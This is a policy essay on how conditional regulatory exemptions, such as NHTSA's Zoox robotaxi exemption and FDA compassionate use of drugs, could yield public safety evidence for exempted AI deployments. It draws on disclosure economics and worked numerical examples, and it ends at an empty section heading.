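# Making exempted AI deployments produce public safety evidence

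## What a conditional exemption is and what evidence it can yield

Regulators sometimes let a company operate outside a safety rule on condition that it reports what happens. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has such an arrangement with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that sets vehicle safety standards. Zoox's cars have no steering wheel, and the standards were written when every car had a human driver. NHTSA (2025) gave Zoox permission to carry members of the public on named roads for a year, without keeping any fares. In return, Zoox had to report monthly on events such as system failures and hard braking, and on the miles each car had driven. NHTSA (2026) then granted a second permission, which covers commercial service until July 2028.

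A conditional exemption lets a firm or person, called the permit holder, operate outside a rule for a limited time or within a limited scope, as long as they meet stated conditions. A reporting condition requires the permit holder to hand over data. Those data become public safety evidence only if people outside the firm and the regulator can read them and use them to judge a risk.

NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* describes a procedure with all the usual parts of a conditional exemption. A manufacturer that wants to put a non-compliant vehicle into commercial use must show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The manufacturer may then build up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. NHTSA sets the terms case by case, and it can change or end the exemption if the exemption no longer serves the public interest or if the applicant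 misled the agency.

An exemption from one rule can give a regulator information about a different risk, including one for which it has no rule yet. NHTSA exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, rear visibility, lamps and brakes. No federal standard covers how well the software drives, and Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) quotes NHTSA's admission that it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it decides on an exemption. But much of what Zoox must report concerns the software. NHTSA wants these data to help it develop a national standard for automated vehicles, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*.

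### Licences, waivers and voluntary disclosure

A licence is permission that the rule itself provides for, given to someone who has met the standard, for example by passing a driving test. A permit holder has not met the standard, but the regulator has excused them from it. An unconditional waiver also excuses its holder, but the regulator gets nothing in return. The *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows that New York's frontier AI bill, as it then stood, excluded universities in this way.

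Firms that disclose data voluntarily can stop without risking a permission. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, while Zoox would put its permission at risk if it stopped sending its mileage. General reporting duties apply to firms whether or not they hold an exemption. Since 2021, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* has required companies named by the agency to report certain crashes.

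A reporting condition reaches only the firms that need an exemption, which are a minority in this industry. Most robotaxis on American roads have ordinary controls and comply with the standards, as the law firm Sidley notes in *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Tesla built its Cybercab for driverless use, but Axios reports that Tesla has not applied for an exemption and will probably certify the car's compliance itself. NHTSA's leverage may also be short-lived, because it is revising all eight standards from which it exempted Zoox, and a company whose design complies with the standards does not need an exemption.

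### Counts, exposure and rates

A count of crashes or other incidents means little until one divides it by exposure, or how much the system was used: miles for cars, patients for drugs, flights for aircraft, sessions for a chatbot. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, faced this problem in the study behind *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took the crash reports companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and kept those serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have called the police. That left 89 crashes for Waymo, 50 for Cruise (a robotaxi company that General Motors owned) and 10 for Zoox.

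Nobody can tell whether Zoox is as safe as it looks on that list, because it had not supplied its mileage. Its ten crashes would be a rate of 10 per million miles if its cars had driven one million miles in those years, but 1 per million if they had driven ten million. For human drivers in the same places, the trade magazine Collision Repair Mag gives the study's figures as 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, or roughly 4.1 per million. Zoox's rate would therefore be about two and a half times the human rate at the lower mileage and a quarter of it at the higher. Only Waymo had supplied the mileage needed to calculate a rate. It had 64 driverless crashes in almost 50 million miles, or about 1.3 per million, which is 68% below the human rate.

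To calculate an event rate, the events and the exposure, such as miles driven, must cover the same activity. Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 25 happened while a person was supervising the car, so dividing all 89 by the driverless miles would have inflated the driverless crash rate by about 39%. The definition of an event matters as much. IIHS judged that only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged would have been reported to police if a human had been driving. About half of all crashes involving human drivers go unreported.

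Small exposure is a harder limit, and exemptions usually cap scale. Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% above that of human drivers, but this was based on only about 555,000 miles. A fleet with the human crash rate would average about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or fewer could have reversed the finding. Even a fleet with no events in N miles may, by a standard rule of thumb, have a true rate as high as 3/N at 95% confidence. To show that its rate is below 4.1 crashes per million miles, a fleet would need about 740,000 miles without one such crash. For a harm a thousand times rarer, it would need about 740 million. Regulators can therefore learn a good deal about common mishaps from a capped exemption, but very little about rare disasters.

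A reporting condition can require data that the general reporting duty does not. NHTSA does not require companies to report their fleet size or mileage under the Standing General Order, and it warns that its published crash counts are not adjusted for either. But it did require Zoox to report mileage for each vehicle. IIHS has since urged the agency to add standardised mileage reports to the general order.

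### Who gets to see the data

Reported data can serve three audiences with different needs. The regulator needs prompt notice, a named company and enough detail to decide whether to intervene. Other firms need to know the cause of a failure so they can look for it in their own systems. The public, which here includes researchers, journalists and insurers, needs incident counts, the amount of use in which those incidents occurred, and a clear account of how the company gathered the data.

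Most reporting conditions require disclosure only to the regulator. Zoox sent its monthly reports to an NHTSA email address, and none of the legible conditions in the 2025 letter calls for their publication. The released copy of the letter also redacts which metrics Zoox had to supply before it could run more than fifty cars at once. NHTSA does publish applications and the terms of its newer operating authorisations, except for material it accepts as confidential. Outsiders can therefore learn much about a permit holder's reporting requirements without seeing what it reported.

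In a regulatory sandbox, firms test products under supervision with some rules waived or penalties suspended. The supervising body often writes a report at the end of the test period. It may publish the report or share it only within government, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*.

Published reports can also omit the details that would be most useful to competitors. NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives under the Standing General Order, but companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened.

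Safety facts sometimes become public under a law other than the one governing the exemption. Between August and December 2025, Zoox found 62 cases in its own field data in which a car had crossed a lane line unnecessarily. The number is public because Zoox had to report it in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090*.

### Four routes to selective reporting

Selective reporting leaves out or softens unfavourable facts, and a permit holder can do it without writing a false sentence. The number of events in a report is roughly a product:

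*reported events = exposure × events per unit of exposure × share detected × share classed as reportable × share disclosed*

A permit holder has some control over each of the last four terms. Take a system that would have 40 events in a million miles of ordinary driving. Its operator keeps to easy streets, which halves the number to 20. Its monitoring catches 16 of them. Staff class 12 of the 16 as reportable, and the company discloses 10. The regulator reads of ten events in a million miles, a quarter of the ordinary rate, and the mileage is perfectly accurate. (The numbers are invented.)

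A company can report only the crashes it learns about, so a company that monitors its cars more carefully can end up with a worse record. NHTSA cautions that a manufacturer with good telemetry (automatic data links from its cars) may report more crashes than a rival simply because it hears about more of them. A company that files an incomplete first report must update it if new facts arrive, but it does not have to look for them.

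**Classifying an event as unreportable.** Somebody has to decide whether a bump counts as a crash or whether a lane crossing was "unnecessary". NHTSA found that companies had sometimes filed automated driving systems as driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise, and vice versa. The two have different reporting thresholds. According to Associated Press' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), IIHS complained that there is no clear standard for which incidents companies must report. Regulators can also change which events are reportable. NHTSA added a property-damage threshold for minor crashes in June 2025, so counts from before and after that date are not comparable.

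**Choosing easy operating conditions.** Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. An operator free to choose its city could greatly improve its average while still reporting every crash.

**Withholding** includes omitting an event that the company knows it should report, and making lawful confidentiality claims that keep a fact from the public but not from the regulator.

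These routes differ in how easy they are to detect. A withheld event normally leaves a trace in the company's own logs, where an inspector with access may find it. A second reviewer can check a doubtful classification if the company kept the video. An event that nobody detected leaves no record, so not looking is the hardest route to prove. It is also the cheapest, and it doesn't require bad intent, because a company that cuts monitoring only to save money gets the same flattering result.

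### Why exempted use may not resemble ordinary use

Regulators often require easy operating conditions. NHTSA barred Zoox's demonstration cars from driving in heavy rain, dense fog or winds above 25 miles an hour, or on icy roads. It also barred children under eight, required an adult companion for older minors and had Zoox tell riders before they boarded that the car was under an exemption. A trained employee had to watch remotely whenever the cars ran. These terms protect people during the trial, but each also removes from the data a situation that a mature service would have to face.

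The size of the resulting error depends on facts that data from the exempted deployment cannot provide. Suppose a system has one event per thousand trips in dry weather and five per thousand in rain. If a fifth of ordinary trips are in rain, the ordinary rate is 1.8 per thousand, but a permit holder allowed to operate only on dry days will report 1.0. Correcting this requires a separate figure for rain, without which the reported rate shows only how the system performs in dry weather.

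Outcomes from patients who receive an unapproved drug outside a trial may also make the drug look worse than it would in a typical patient, because these patients have usually run out of approved treatments.

### Two kinds of exempted AI deployment

An AI deployment is exempted when a regulator excuses the operator of an AI product from a sector's rules, or excuses the developer of a frontier model from a rule written for frontier AI. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

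Zoox's cars are one example of an exempted product. Utah grants AI pilots up to two years of relief from state rules, and the Future of Privacy Forum cites a 2025 count of 31 national sandboxes focused on AI.

As of early December 2026, no published law in force anywhere appears to excuse a frontier developer from a frontier AI rule in exchange for safety data, and no exempted frontier model appears to exist. The nearest laws are the California, New York and Illinois statutes on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out. These statutes impose general duties, and the Illinois one takes effect only in 2027. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, which is also the purpose of a reporting condition. But developers in California owe this evidence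 because the law covers them, and they get no relief from another rule in return.

An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, came closer. A draft would have let developers determine for themselves whether a model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, as Lawfare recounts. Newer plans, including independent monitors inside AI companies in California and a federal FRONTIER Act, were still proposals in late November, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported on them in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

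This finding has one gap, because the Trump administration had not published its federal framework for AI models by mid-October 2026. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists which models the framework covers among the things outsiders do not know. The framework may contain exemptions with reporting conditions, but if so, those conditions have yet to produce any evidence that the public can read.

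## What economic theory predicts about forced disclosure

Nobody outside government can yet observe how a frontier AI developer behaves under a reporting condition, so predictions have to come from other industries or from theory. Economists have worked on the theory since about 1980, mostly by modeling sellers and buyers. A permit holder is in roughly the seller's position, and the regulator and the public are in the buyer's. In these models, firms reveal everything they know without being required to under some assumptions, but under others a duty to reveal leads them to find out less.

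### Unravelling

Suppose five robotaxi companies have true crash rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per million miles. Each company knows its own rate and can either publish it with proof or say nothing, but it may not lie. If all five stay silent, outsiders can only assume that each has the average rate, which is 3. The companies with rates of 1 and 2 then look worse than they are, so they publish. The other three average 4, so the company with a rate of 3 publishes too. That leaves an average of 4.5, and the company with a rate of 4 publishes. Only the worst company is still silent, and everyone can work out its rate. Economists call this unravelling.

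Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that even a seller with no rivals has reason to disclose quality voluntarily. In his example, a seller has boxes that may hold up to 100 apples. If the label promises at least six, a careful buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

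Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for games of persuasion, in which an interested party, such as a regulated firm, chooses which data to show a decision-maker, such as a regulator. The decision-maker assumes that any withheld data are very unfavourable, so the firm shows everything.

If permit holders behaved like this, a regulator would only need to ban lying. But when Cruise and Zoox did not supply their mileage, outsiders did not simply assume that their cars were as dangerous as possible.

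The argument holds only if the firm knows its own risk, outsiders know that it does, and the firm can prove what it discloses at no cost. Outsiders must also notice when something is missing and assume the worst. Milgrom admits that his version is extreme, because the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

People often fail to treat silence as a sign of bad news. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes a laboratory game in which players with information disclosed the good news and withheld the bad. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a market in which some customers are unaware that a product might have a harmful effect. The more such customers there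 are, the less likely the firm is to disclose the effect. This matters for new technologies, because a reader who has never thought of a type of failure won't notice that a report omits it.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's facts, and found that the seller reports the most favourable ones. If a permit holder has forty test results and the regulator's form has room for five, the regulator should expect the best five. Hotz shows that competing firms may withhold evidence of high quality as well as low when better-informed customers would force them to cut prices.

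### When outsiders cannot tell whether a firm has data

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price. Part of his answer was that investors cannot be sure managers have the information.

Unravelling can stop when some companies have no data to disclose. Suppose 50 of 100 robotaxi companies have never measured their crash rate. The other 50 know theirs, with ten companies at each rate from 1 to 5. Those with rates of 1, 2 and 3 publish. The silent group then consists of the 50 companies without data, whose true rates average 3, and the 20 companies with rates of 4 or 5, so its average is about 3.4. A company with a rate of 4 looks better if it stays silent, so it does. The companies without data look slightly worse, on average, than they are.

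Companies with high crash rates find it harder to hide when few companies lack data. If only ten of the 100 companies had no data, and the other 90 were spread evenly over the five rates, only those of the 90 with a rate of 5 would stay silent. Outsiders would estimate the silent group's average rate at about 4.3. A reporting condition can therefore improve disclosure just by requiring every permit holder to log its miles and crashes, because "we have no data" would no longer be a believable excuse.

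A firm that has no data would like to prove it. Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) assumes that a private auditor cannot certify this, because the auditor cannot discover what the firm knows. A government has a better chance, since it can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas.

### The incentive not to test

A regulator could order firms to disclose whatever they know, but firms also decide how much to learn. Polinsky and Shavell compare voluntary and mandatory disclosure when each firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is. Voluntary disclosure encourages testing for two reasons. A firm that tests can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, and if a firm doesn't test, customers wonder whether it is hiding something.

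Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests has to publish a bad result. Customers assume that a silent firm never tested, and they treat its product as average. Testing is therefore worth less to the firm than it would be under voluntary disclosure, so fewer firms test, although the public sees every result. Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, and they found no simple condition that determines which.

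A duty to disclose can discourage testing even when tests are free, the case Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) studied in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*. When a firm may withhold the result of a free test, outsiders will assume that it ran the test and is hiding a bad result. Under a duty to disclose, they can infer that a law-abiding firm with nothing to report did not test, so its silence does not suggest a bad result.

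Some tests only help a seller get a better price, so less testing is not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives firms too strong an incentive to investigate, and that a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. Buyers, however, may not look for useful information unless they can keep it to themselves. A permit holder is more like a seller, so Shavell's result favours a reporting duty.

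But Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that this result assumes seller and buyer start out equally well informed. In their example, a homeowner who has lived in a house for ten years suspects there is water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor to check. If owners must disclose what a surveyor finds, those with the most reason to suspect water may decide not to check, so that buyers assume their houses are sound. An engineer who suspects a fault in a car's braking software is in a similar position, and the regulator would very much want that engineer to investigate.

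Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a rule that requires sellers to disclose only after the contract is signed. This gives sellers a stronger incentive to investigate than an up-front duty does, but a weaker one than if they never had to disclose. For a permit, the equivalent would be letting the firm report some findings after the regulator has decided on renewal. The regulator would get more findings, but too late to use them in that decision.

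### A worked testing decision

Suppose an AI developer with a permit is deciding whether to test its model for a particular flaw. The test costs 5 and always finds the flaw if there is one. The probability of a flaw is 0.2. A flaw that nobody finds causes an accident half the time, and an accident costs the developer 100. Fixing a flaw costs 10. (The numbers are invented, and the unit could be millions of dollars.) If the developer can fix a flaw without telling anyone, its expected costs are:

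*not testing: 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10*

*testing and quietly fixing: 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 7*

The developer therefore tests. Now suppose the permit requires it to report any flaw it finds, and that a reported flaw costs it 60, with 10 for the repair and 50 for the consequences of reporting. The 50 could be a fine, but it could also come from a lower chance of renewing the permit. If renewal is worth 200 to the developer and a reported flaw cuts the chance of renewal by 25 percentage points, the expected loss is 50.

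*testing and reporting: 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 17*

Not testing still costs the developer only 10, so it doesn't test. The chance of an accident rises from zero to one in ten, and the regulator receives a report that lists no flaws.

How cheap would reporting have to be for the developer to test? If *R* is the full cost of a reported flaw, the developer tests when 5 + 0.2*R* is less than 10, which means when *R* is below 25. The repair takes up 10 of that, leaving at most 15 for penalties, delays and bad publicity. In general, the developer tests if

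*R < aL − c/p*

where *a* is the chance that an unfound flaw causes an accident, *L* is the cost of an accident to the developer, *c* is the cost of the test and *p* is the probability of a flaw. Here *aL* is 50, the average cost of leaving a flaw alone, and *c/p* is 25, the amount the developer spends on tests for each flaw it finds.

A regulator could pay for the test, but this works only if *R* is below 50. At 60, the developer would refuse even a free test, because finding a flaw would cost it more than leaving the flaw alone. The developer has even less reason to test for rare flaws. If the probability of a flaw were 0.1, the threshold would fall to zero, and the developer would not test even if it could make repairs in secret. Treating reports leniently will therefore not get developers to test for rare flaws unless the tests are cheap or accidents would cost the developer a great deal.

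Making accidents more costly to the developer does encourage testing. If an accident cost it 200, the threshold would be 75, and it would test even with *R* at 60. Polinsky and Shavell find something similar under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then don't need to know the risk, since they will be compensated, but the firm still wants to know it to set its prices. However, a firm cannot pay more than it owns, so once a possible disaster would cost more than the developer's total assets, a bigger one gives it no more reason to test.

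### Requiring the test itself

If the permit requires the test as well as the report, the developer can no longer save money by skipping the test. This table compares four sets of terms, assuming the developer complies with them and fixes every flaw it finds.

| Terms of the permit | What the developer does | Expected cost to the developer | Chance of an accident | Chance that the regulator learns of a flaw |
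|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | Tests, fixes quietly | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Duty to report, *R* = 60 | Does not test | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Duty to report, *R* = 20 | Tests, reports | 9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Duty to test and report, *R* = 60 | Tests, reports | 17 | 0 | 0.2 |

Polinsky and Shavell accept that a duty to disclose would be desirable if the government could regulate testing perfectly. They doubt that it can, because regulators know too little about what each firm should be testing.

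Checking that a test took place is the easier part. In the example, skipping a required test saves the developer 7. If the regulator catches one skipped test in ten, a fine of more than 70 makes skipping unprofitable.

It is harder to make sure that the test is any good. Suppose the developer can meet the requirement with a weak test that costs 1 and finds the flaw only one time in ten:

*weak test: 1 + 0.2 × (0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 50) = 11.2*

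The weak test costs the developer 5.8 less than the proper test. The test itself is cheaper by 4. The other 1.8 is saved because the weak test usually misses the flaw, and a missed flaw costs the developer 50 on average, while a reported one costs 60. The regulator therefore has to specify the test, but any specification leaves things out. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and that mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for how poisonous the smoke is.

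DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz's *Test Design* (2019) concludes that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a planner could improve the outcome by raising the pass standard. This suggests that whoever issues a permit should set the test and pass mark in advance and ask for the underlying scores.

Herresthal shows that a regulator isn't always better off seeing every test a firm chooses to run. In her model, the firm and the decision-maker would agree if they knew the facts for certain, but the decision-maker has a higher safety standard. When the decision-maker is inclined to keep the product on the market and the conflict between the two is large, both do better if testing is hidden and the firm can choose what to disclose. When the conflict is smaller, hidden testing helps the firm and hurts the decision-maker. The firm in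 this model is free not to test, so the result is a reason for caution about monitoring voluntary tests, but not an argument against requiring tests.

Requiring a test also makes the permit less attractive. With *R* at 60, a developer expects to lose 17 if it must test and report, but 10 if it must only report. A developer that values the permit at 12 will therefore apply if it must only report, but not if it must also test. If it doesn't apply, the regulator learns nothing from it, but the public also avoids the risk of its exempted product.

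### Lighter penalties for firms that report themselves

With *R* at 60, a developer that has run the test and found a flaw can still save 50 by repairing it and saying nothing. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, explain how to get people to report their own violations. Someone who has broken a rule will report it if the penalty for reporting is no higher than the expected penalty for silence, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the fine for hiding a violation is 200 and the regulator catches one in four, the expected penalty for silence is 50, so violators will report if the penalty for reporting is 50 or slightly less.

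This discount doesn't encourage violations, because anyone considering one still expects to lose about 50. It also saves the regulator work. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms have committed a violation and the regulator inspects one firm in ten. Without self-reporting, it makes 100 inspections. If the 200 violators report themselves, it needs to inspect only one in ten of the remaining 800, or 80. Early reports can also limit the damage, for example by letting others contain a toxic spill.

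The discount has to be larger when detection is less likely. If the regulator catches only one hidden violation in twenty, the penalty for reporting has to fall to 10. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small. They also suggested that some violators stay silent because they underestimate the chance of being caught or don't know they have broken a rule.

That last group matters most here because our developer doesn't know about the flaw until it tests. A penalty of 50 for reporting would satisfy Kaplow and Shavell's condition, and a developer that already knew of a flaw would report it. But *R* would still be 60, so our developer would not test. Testing is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 15. A reporting condition meant to produce new evidence therefore needs to be much more lenient than one meant only to make firms report what they already know.

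Tougher enforcement can make things worse if reporting stays expensive. *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) finds that stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also reduces the search for information, and concludes that the best policy may tolerate some selective reporting. In our example, keep *R* at 60 and suppose the expected penalty for hiding a flaw is 10. Testing and hiding then costs 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9, so the developer tests and repairs the flaw in secret. If the regulator doubles the expected penalty to 20, testing and hiding costs 11, and the developer stops testing. This ends the hiding but leaves any flaw unrepaired. The regulator in this example can avoid the problem by making reports cheaper before it increases enforcement.

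One way to do this is a use protection, which limits how a regulator may use reported data against the party that reported it. US aviation has one for pilots who report their own mistakes, and the Right to Try law has one for makers of unapproved drugs. The drawback is that a penalty of 15 no longer matches the expected penalty for silence, so a firm that knowingly breaks a rule faces a lower penalty than before. A regulator could reduce this problem by offering the low penalty only for flaws that a developer found through testing, not for those it already knew about when it released the model.

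### What the models leave out

Most of these models describe a single encounter. Grossman leaves out long-term relationships because a seller who will never meet the buyer again has the strongest reason to mislead. A permit holder that expects to apply for renewal has more to lose if the regulator catches it hiding something. But the prospect of renewal can also deter it from reporting flaws, as in the example. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether the regulator treats a reported flaw as a sign of danger or of candour.

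The reputational harm *R* depends on what other firms do. One more reported flaw attracts little attention when every developer reports several a year, but a developer that is the only one reporting may get all the bad publicity. *R* is therefore highest for whoever reports first, and a condition that applies to several developers at once could reduce it for each of them.

If there is a one-in-five chance that an employee reveals a secret repair, and the revelation costs the developer 100, the expected cost of hiding a flaw rises by 20. In the example, the developer then stops testing, as it does under tougher enforcement. But employees can also reveal that managers ignored a warning and decided not to test. If this risk added 5 to the expected cost of not testing, the threshold for *R* would rise from 25 to 50. Whistleblower protection would therefore encourage testing more if it covered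 decisions not to test as well as concealed results.

Leaks also make a firm's behaviour harder to predict. *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News* (Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer, 2024) models a manager who must choose between disclosing and staying silent before knowing what outside news, true or false, will appear. The model has no equilibrium in which managers follow a fixed rule, so two managers with the same facts may act differently.

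Polinsky and Shavell assume that each firm makes a different product, so one firm's test results have no bearing on another firm's product. This is doubtful for frontier AI, because developers train their models in similar ways and a flaw in one may well exist in others. A developer that pays for a test and reports the results gives its rivals useful information for free, and it has no reason to consider their benefit when deciding whether to test. For flaws that several models are likely to share, a regulator may get more evidence by paying for one common test, or by splitting the cost among permit holders, than by letting each decide alone.

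## Case reports from compassionate use of unapproved drugs

American law offers two ways to treat a patient with a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved. Under the older one, expanded access (also called compassionate use), FDA may use what it learns about harm when it later decides whether to approve the drug. The Right to Try Act of 2018 mostly bars FDA from doing so. Comparing the two gives a rough test of this kind of restriction, called use protection, which in theory should make firms more willing to take part and to report.

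### How expanded access works

A patient qualifies for expanded access if they have a serious or immediately life-threatening illness, have no comparable treatment and cannot join a clinical trial. Their doctor first asks the manufacturer for the drug, and the manufacturer may refuse. If it agrees, FDA checks that the possible benefit justifies the risk and that supplying the drug won't interfere with trials. An ethics committee also reviews the treatment plan. In an emergency, FDA can give permission by telephone, usually within hours, and the paperwork follows.

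FDA rarely refuses compassionate use requests. It allowed 5,697 of the 5,753 it reviewed in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, according to *Investigational New Drugs* (2017), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Little is known about how often manufacturers refuse, because the requests they turn down never reach FDA.

About 96% of the requests were for a single patient. The rest covered groups, sometimes of several hundred people, and FDA does not count the patients treated in them. Without that count, nobody can calculate a rate of harm for the programme as a whole.

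An adverse event is any unwelcome medical occurrence in a patient who takes the drug, whether or not the drug caused it. It counts as a suspected adverse reaction if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. Reporting duties depend on who runs the treatment. A manufacturer can add a treatment plan to the application under which it already tests the drug, and the doctor then reports to the manufacturer, or the doctor can file a separate application for one patient and report to FDA directly.

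| Route | Who reports to whom | What they report | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded access run by the manufacturer | Doctor to manufacturer | Serious adverse events | As they occur |
| | Manufacturer to FDA | Suspected reactions that are serious and unexpected | Within 15 days, or 7 if the patient dies |
| | Manufacturer to FDA | All adverse events | Yearly |
| Expanded access run by the doctor | Doctor to FDA | Suspected reactions that are serious and unexpected | Within 15 days, or 7 if the patient dies |
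| | Doctor to FDA | A summary of the results, including adverse effects | After treatment |
| Right to Try | Manufacturer to FDA | Doses, patients, uses and known serious adverse events | Yearly |

Very little evidence from compassionate use becomes public. *Characterizing expanded access and compassionate use programs for experimental drugs* found that only 2% of the 398 programmes it examined on the federal trial registry had posted results there.

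### What one patient's outcome can show

If a man of eighty with advanced cancer has a heart attack two weeks after taking an unapproved drug, the drug may have caused it, but men that age also have heart attacks without the drug. In slides from December 2016, FDA gave a heart attack at eighty as an example of an event that nobody can interpret in a single patient. FDA's *Expanded Access*, a web page for manufacturers, adds that patients who receive drugs under compassionate use may have more advanced disease than people in trials, have other illnesses or be taking other treatments.

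A control group deals with this by showing how often the event happens without the drug. Suppose 30% of patients this ill have a serious event within three months whatever they take, and a new drug raises that to 40%. In a trial with 500 patients in each group, about 200 would have an event with the drug and 150 without it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Now suppose that ten patients receive the drug outside a trial and four of them have an event. A harmless drug would do at least that badly in about 35% of such groups. And even if the doctors somehow knew that the drug had raised the risk to 40%, it would be responsible for only one event in four, and the case reports would not show which one. (The numbers are invented.)

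Case reports are much stronger evidence when doctors know what would have happened without the drug. Glucarpidase treats patients whose kidneys cannot clear methotrexate, a cancer drug, from the blood. The FDA approved it based mainly on an expanded access study, because blood samples taken before and after treatment showed the effect in each patient. The FDA also approved uridine triacetate, an antidote to two other cancer drugs, based on two expanded access studies with 60 and 75 patients, 97% of whom survived.

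Data from expanded access can also supplement a trial. Dinutuximab treats high-risk neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. Its approval rested mainly on a randomised trial of 226 patients, but FDA also considered safety data from 793 patients in an expanded access study, and the drug's label includes those data. A group that large is more likely to reveal less common side effects. If half the trial patients received the drug, a side effect that affects one patient in 200 had a 43% chance of appearing at least once among them, compared with 98% among the 793 expanded access patients. But for events that are common in children this ill, FDA still needed the trial to distinguish the drug's effects from the cancer's.

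A small group of patients can provide enough evidence when it only has to extend a known result. Records of 19 expanded access patients helped the FDA extend the approval of eculizumab to children with a rare disease that damages the kidneys, because the patients' results matched those of adults in earlier studies.

### Missing details and too many alarms

Most requests, however, come from a doctor who wants to treat one patient, and research is an afterthought. FDA staff examined 1,332 single-patient cancer requests from 2012 to 2014 and found the patient's age in only 62% of them. They also read 100 letters that doctors had sent when closing such cases, and judged the information "generally not useful". A doctor might write that the patient had stopped taking the drug because the cancer had progressed, without listing any adverse events or saying whether the tumour had shrunk first.

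FDA had received annual reports for only about 15% of these requests. Doctors may still have followed the rules, because an annual report is due only if treatment lasts at least a year, and many of these patients may not have lived that long. FDA concluded that single-patient requests were unlikely to produce useful data unless someone planned for it.

The agency can still learn from the requests themselves. According to Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access Data Can Support Approval Decisions, US FDA Says*, officials recalled cases in which several patients with similar profiles asked for the same drug and FDA suggested that the manufacturer consider another study.

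Manufacturers often send FDA too much rather than too little. The best evidence covers all unapproved drugs under test, so most of the reports in it probably come from trials rather than from compassionate use. *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (Mezher, 2016) describes a random sample that Jonathan Jarow and other FDA officials took of 160 expedited reports from 2015, which are those subject to the 15-day or 7-day deadline. Only 38 described an event that was serious, unexpected and possibly due to the drug. In 16 of those 38, doctors would anticipate the event in such patients anyway. That leaves 22 informative reports, or 14% of the sample.

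FDA's cancer office received an average of 17,686 expedited reports a year from 2006 to 2014. That is about 71 every working day, and if the sample is typical, about ten of those were informative. FDA changed its rules in 2010 to reduce uninformative reports, but the total rose slightly.

The officials attribute over-reporting partly to liability and unclear reporting thresholds. A company may end up in court if it leaves out a report that later proves important, but it loses almost nothing by sending a useless one. Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says* quotes Jarow complaining that companies "pull the fire alarm" too often. A reviewer reading sixty uninformative reports a day could easily miss an important one, so over-reporting can hide a risk as effectively as not reporting it.

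FDA tried again in December 2025 with final guidance on safety reporting. The guidance is meant to reduce reports of events that do not reflect a real change in risk, according to RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025). RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, notes that FDA also revised its advice on aggregate analysis, in which a company looks at many events together. Aggregate analysis makes sense for the same reason that trials have control groups. A company that compares how often heart attacks occur with and without its drug can send FDA one report showing whether the drug raises the risk, instead of fifty reports of individual heart attacks that can't show this.

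### Do bad outcomes sink drugs?

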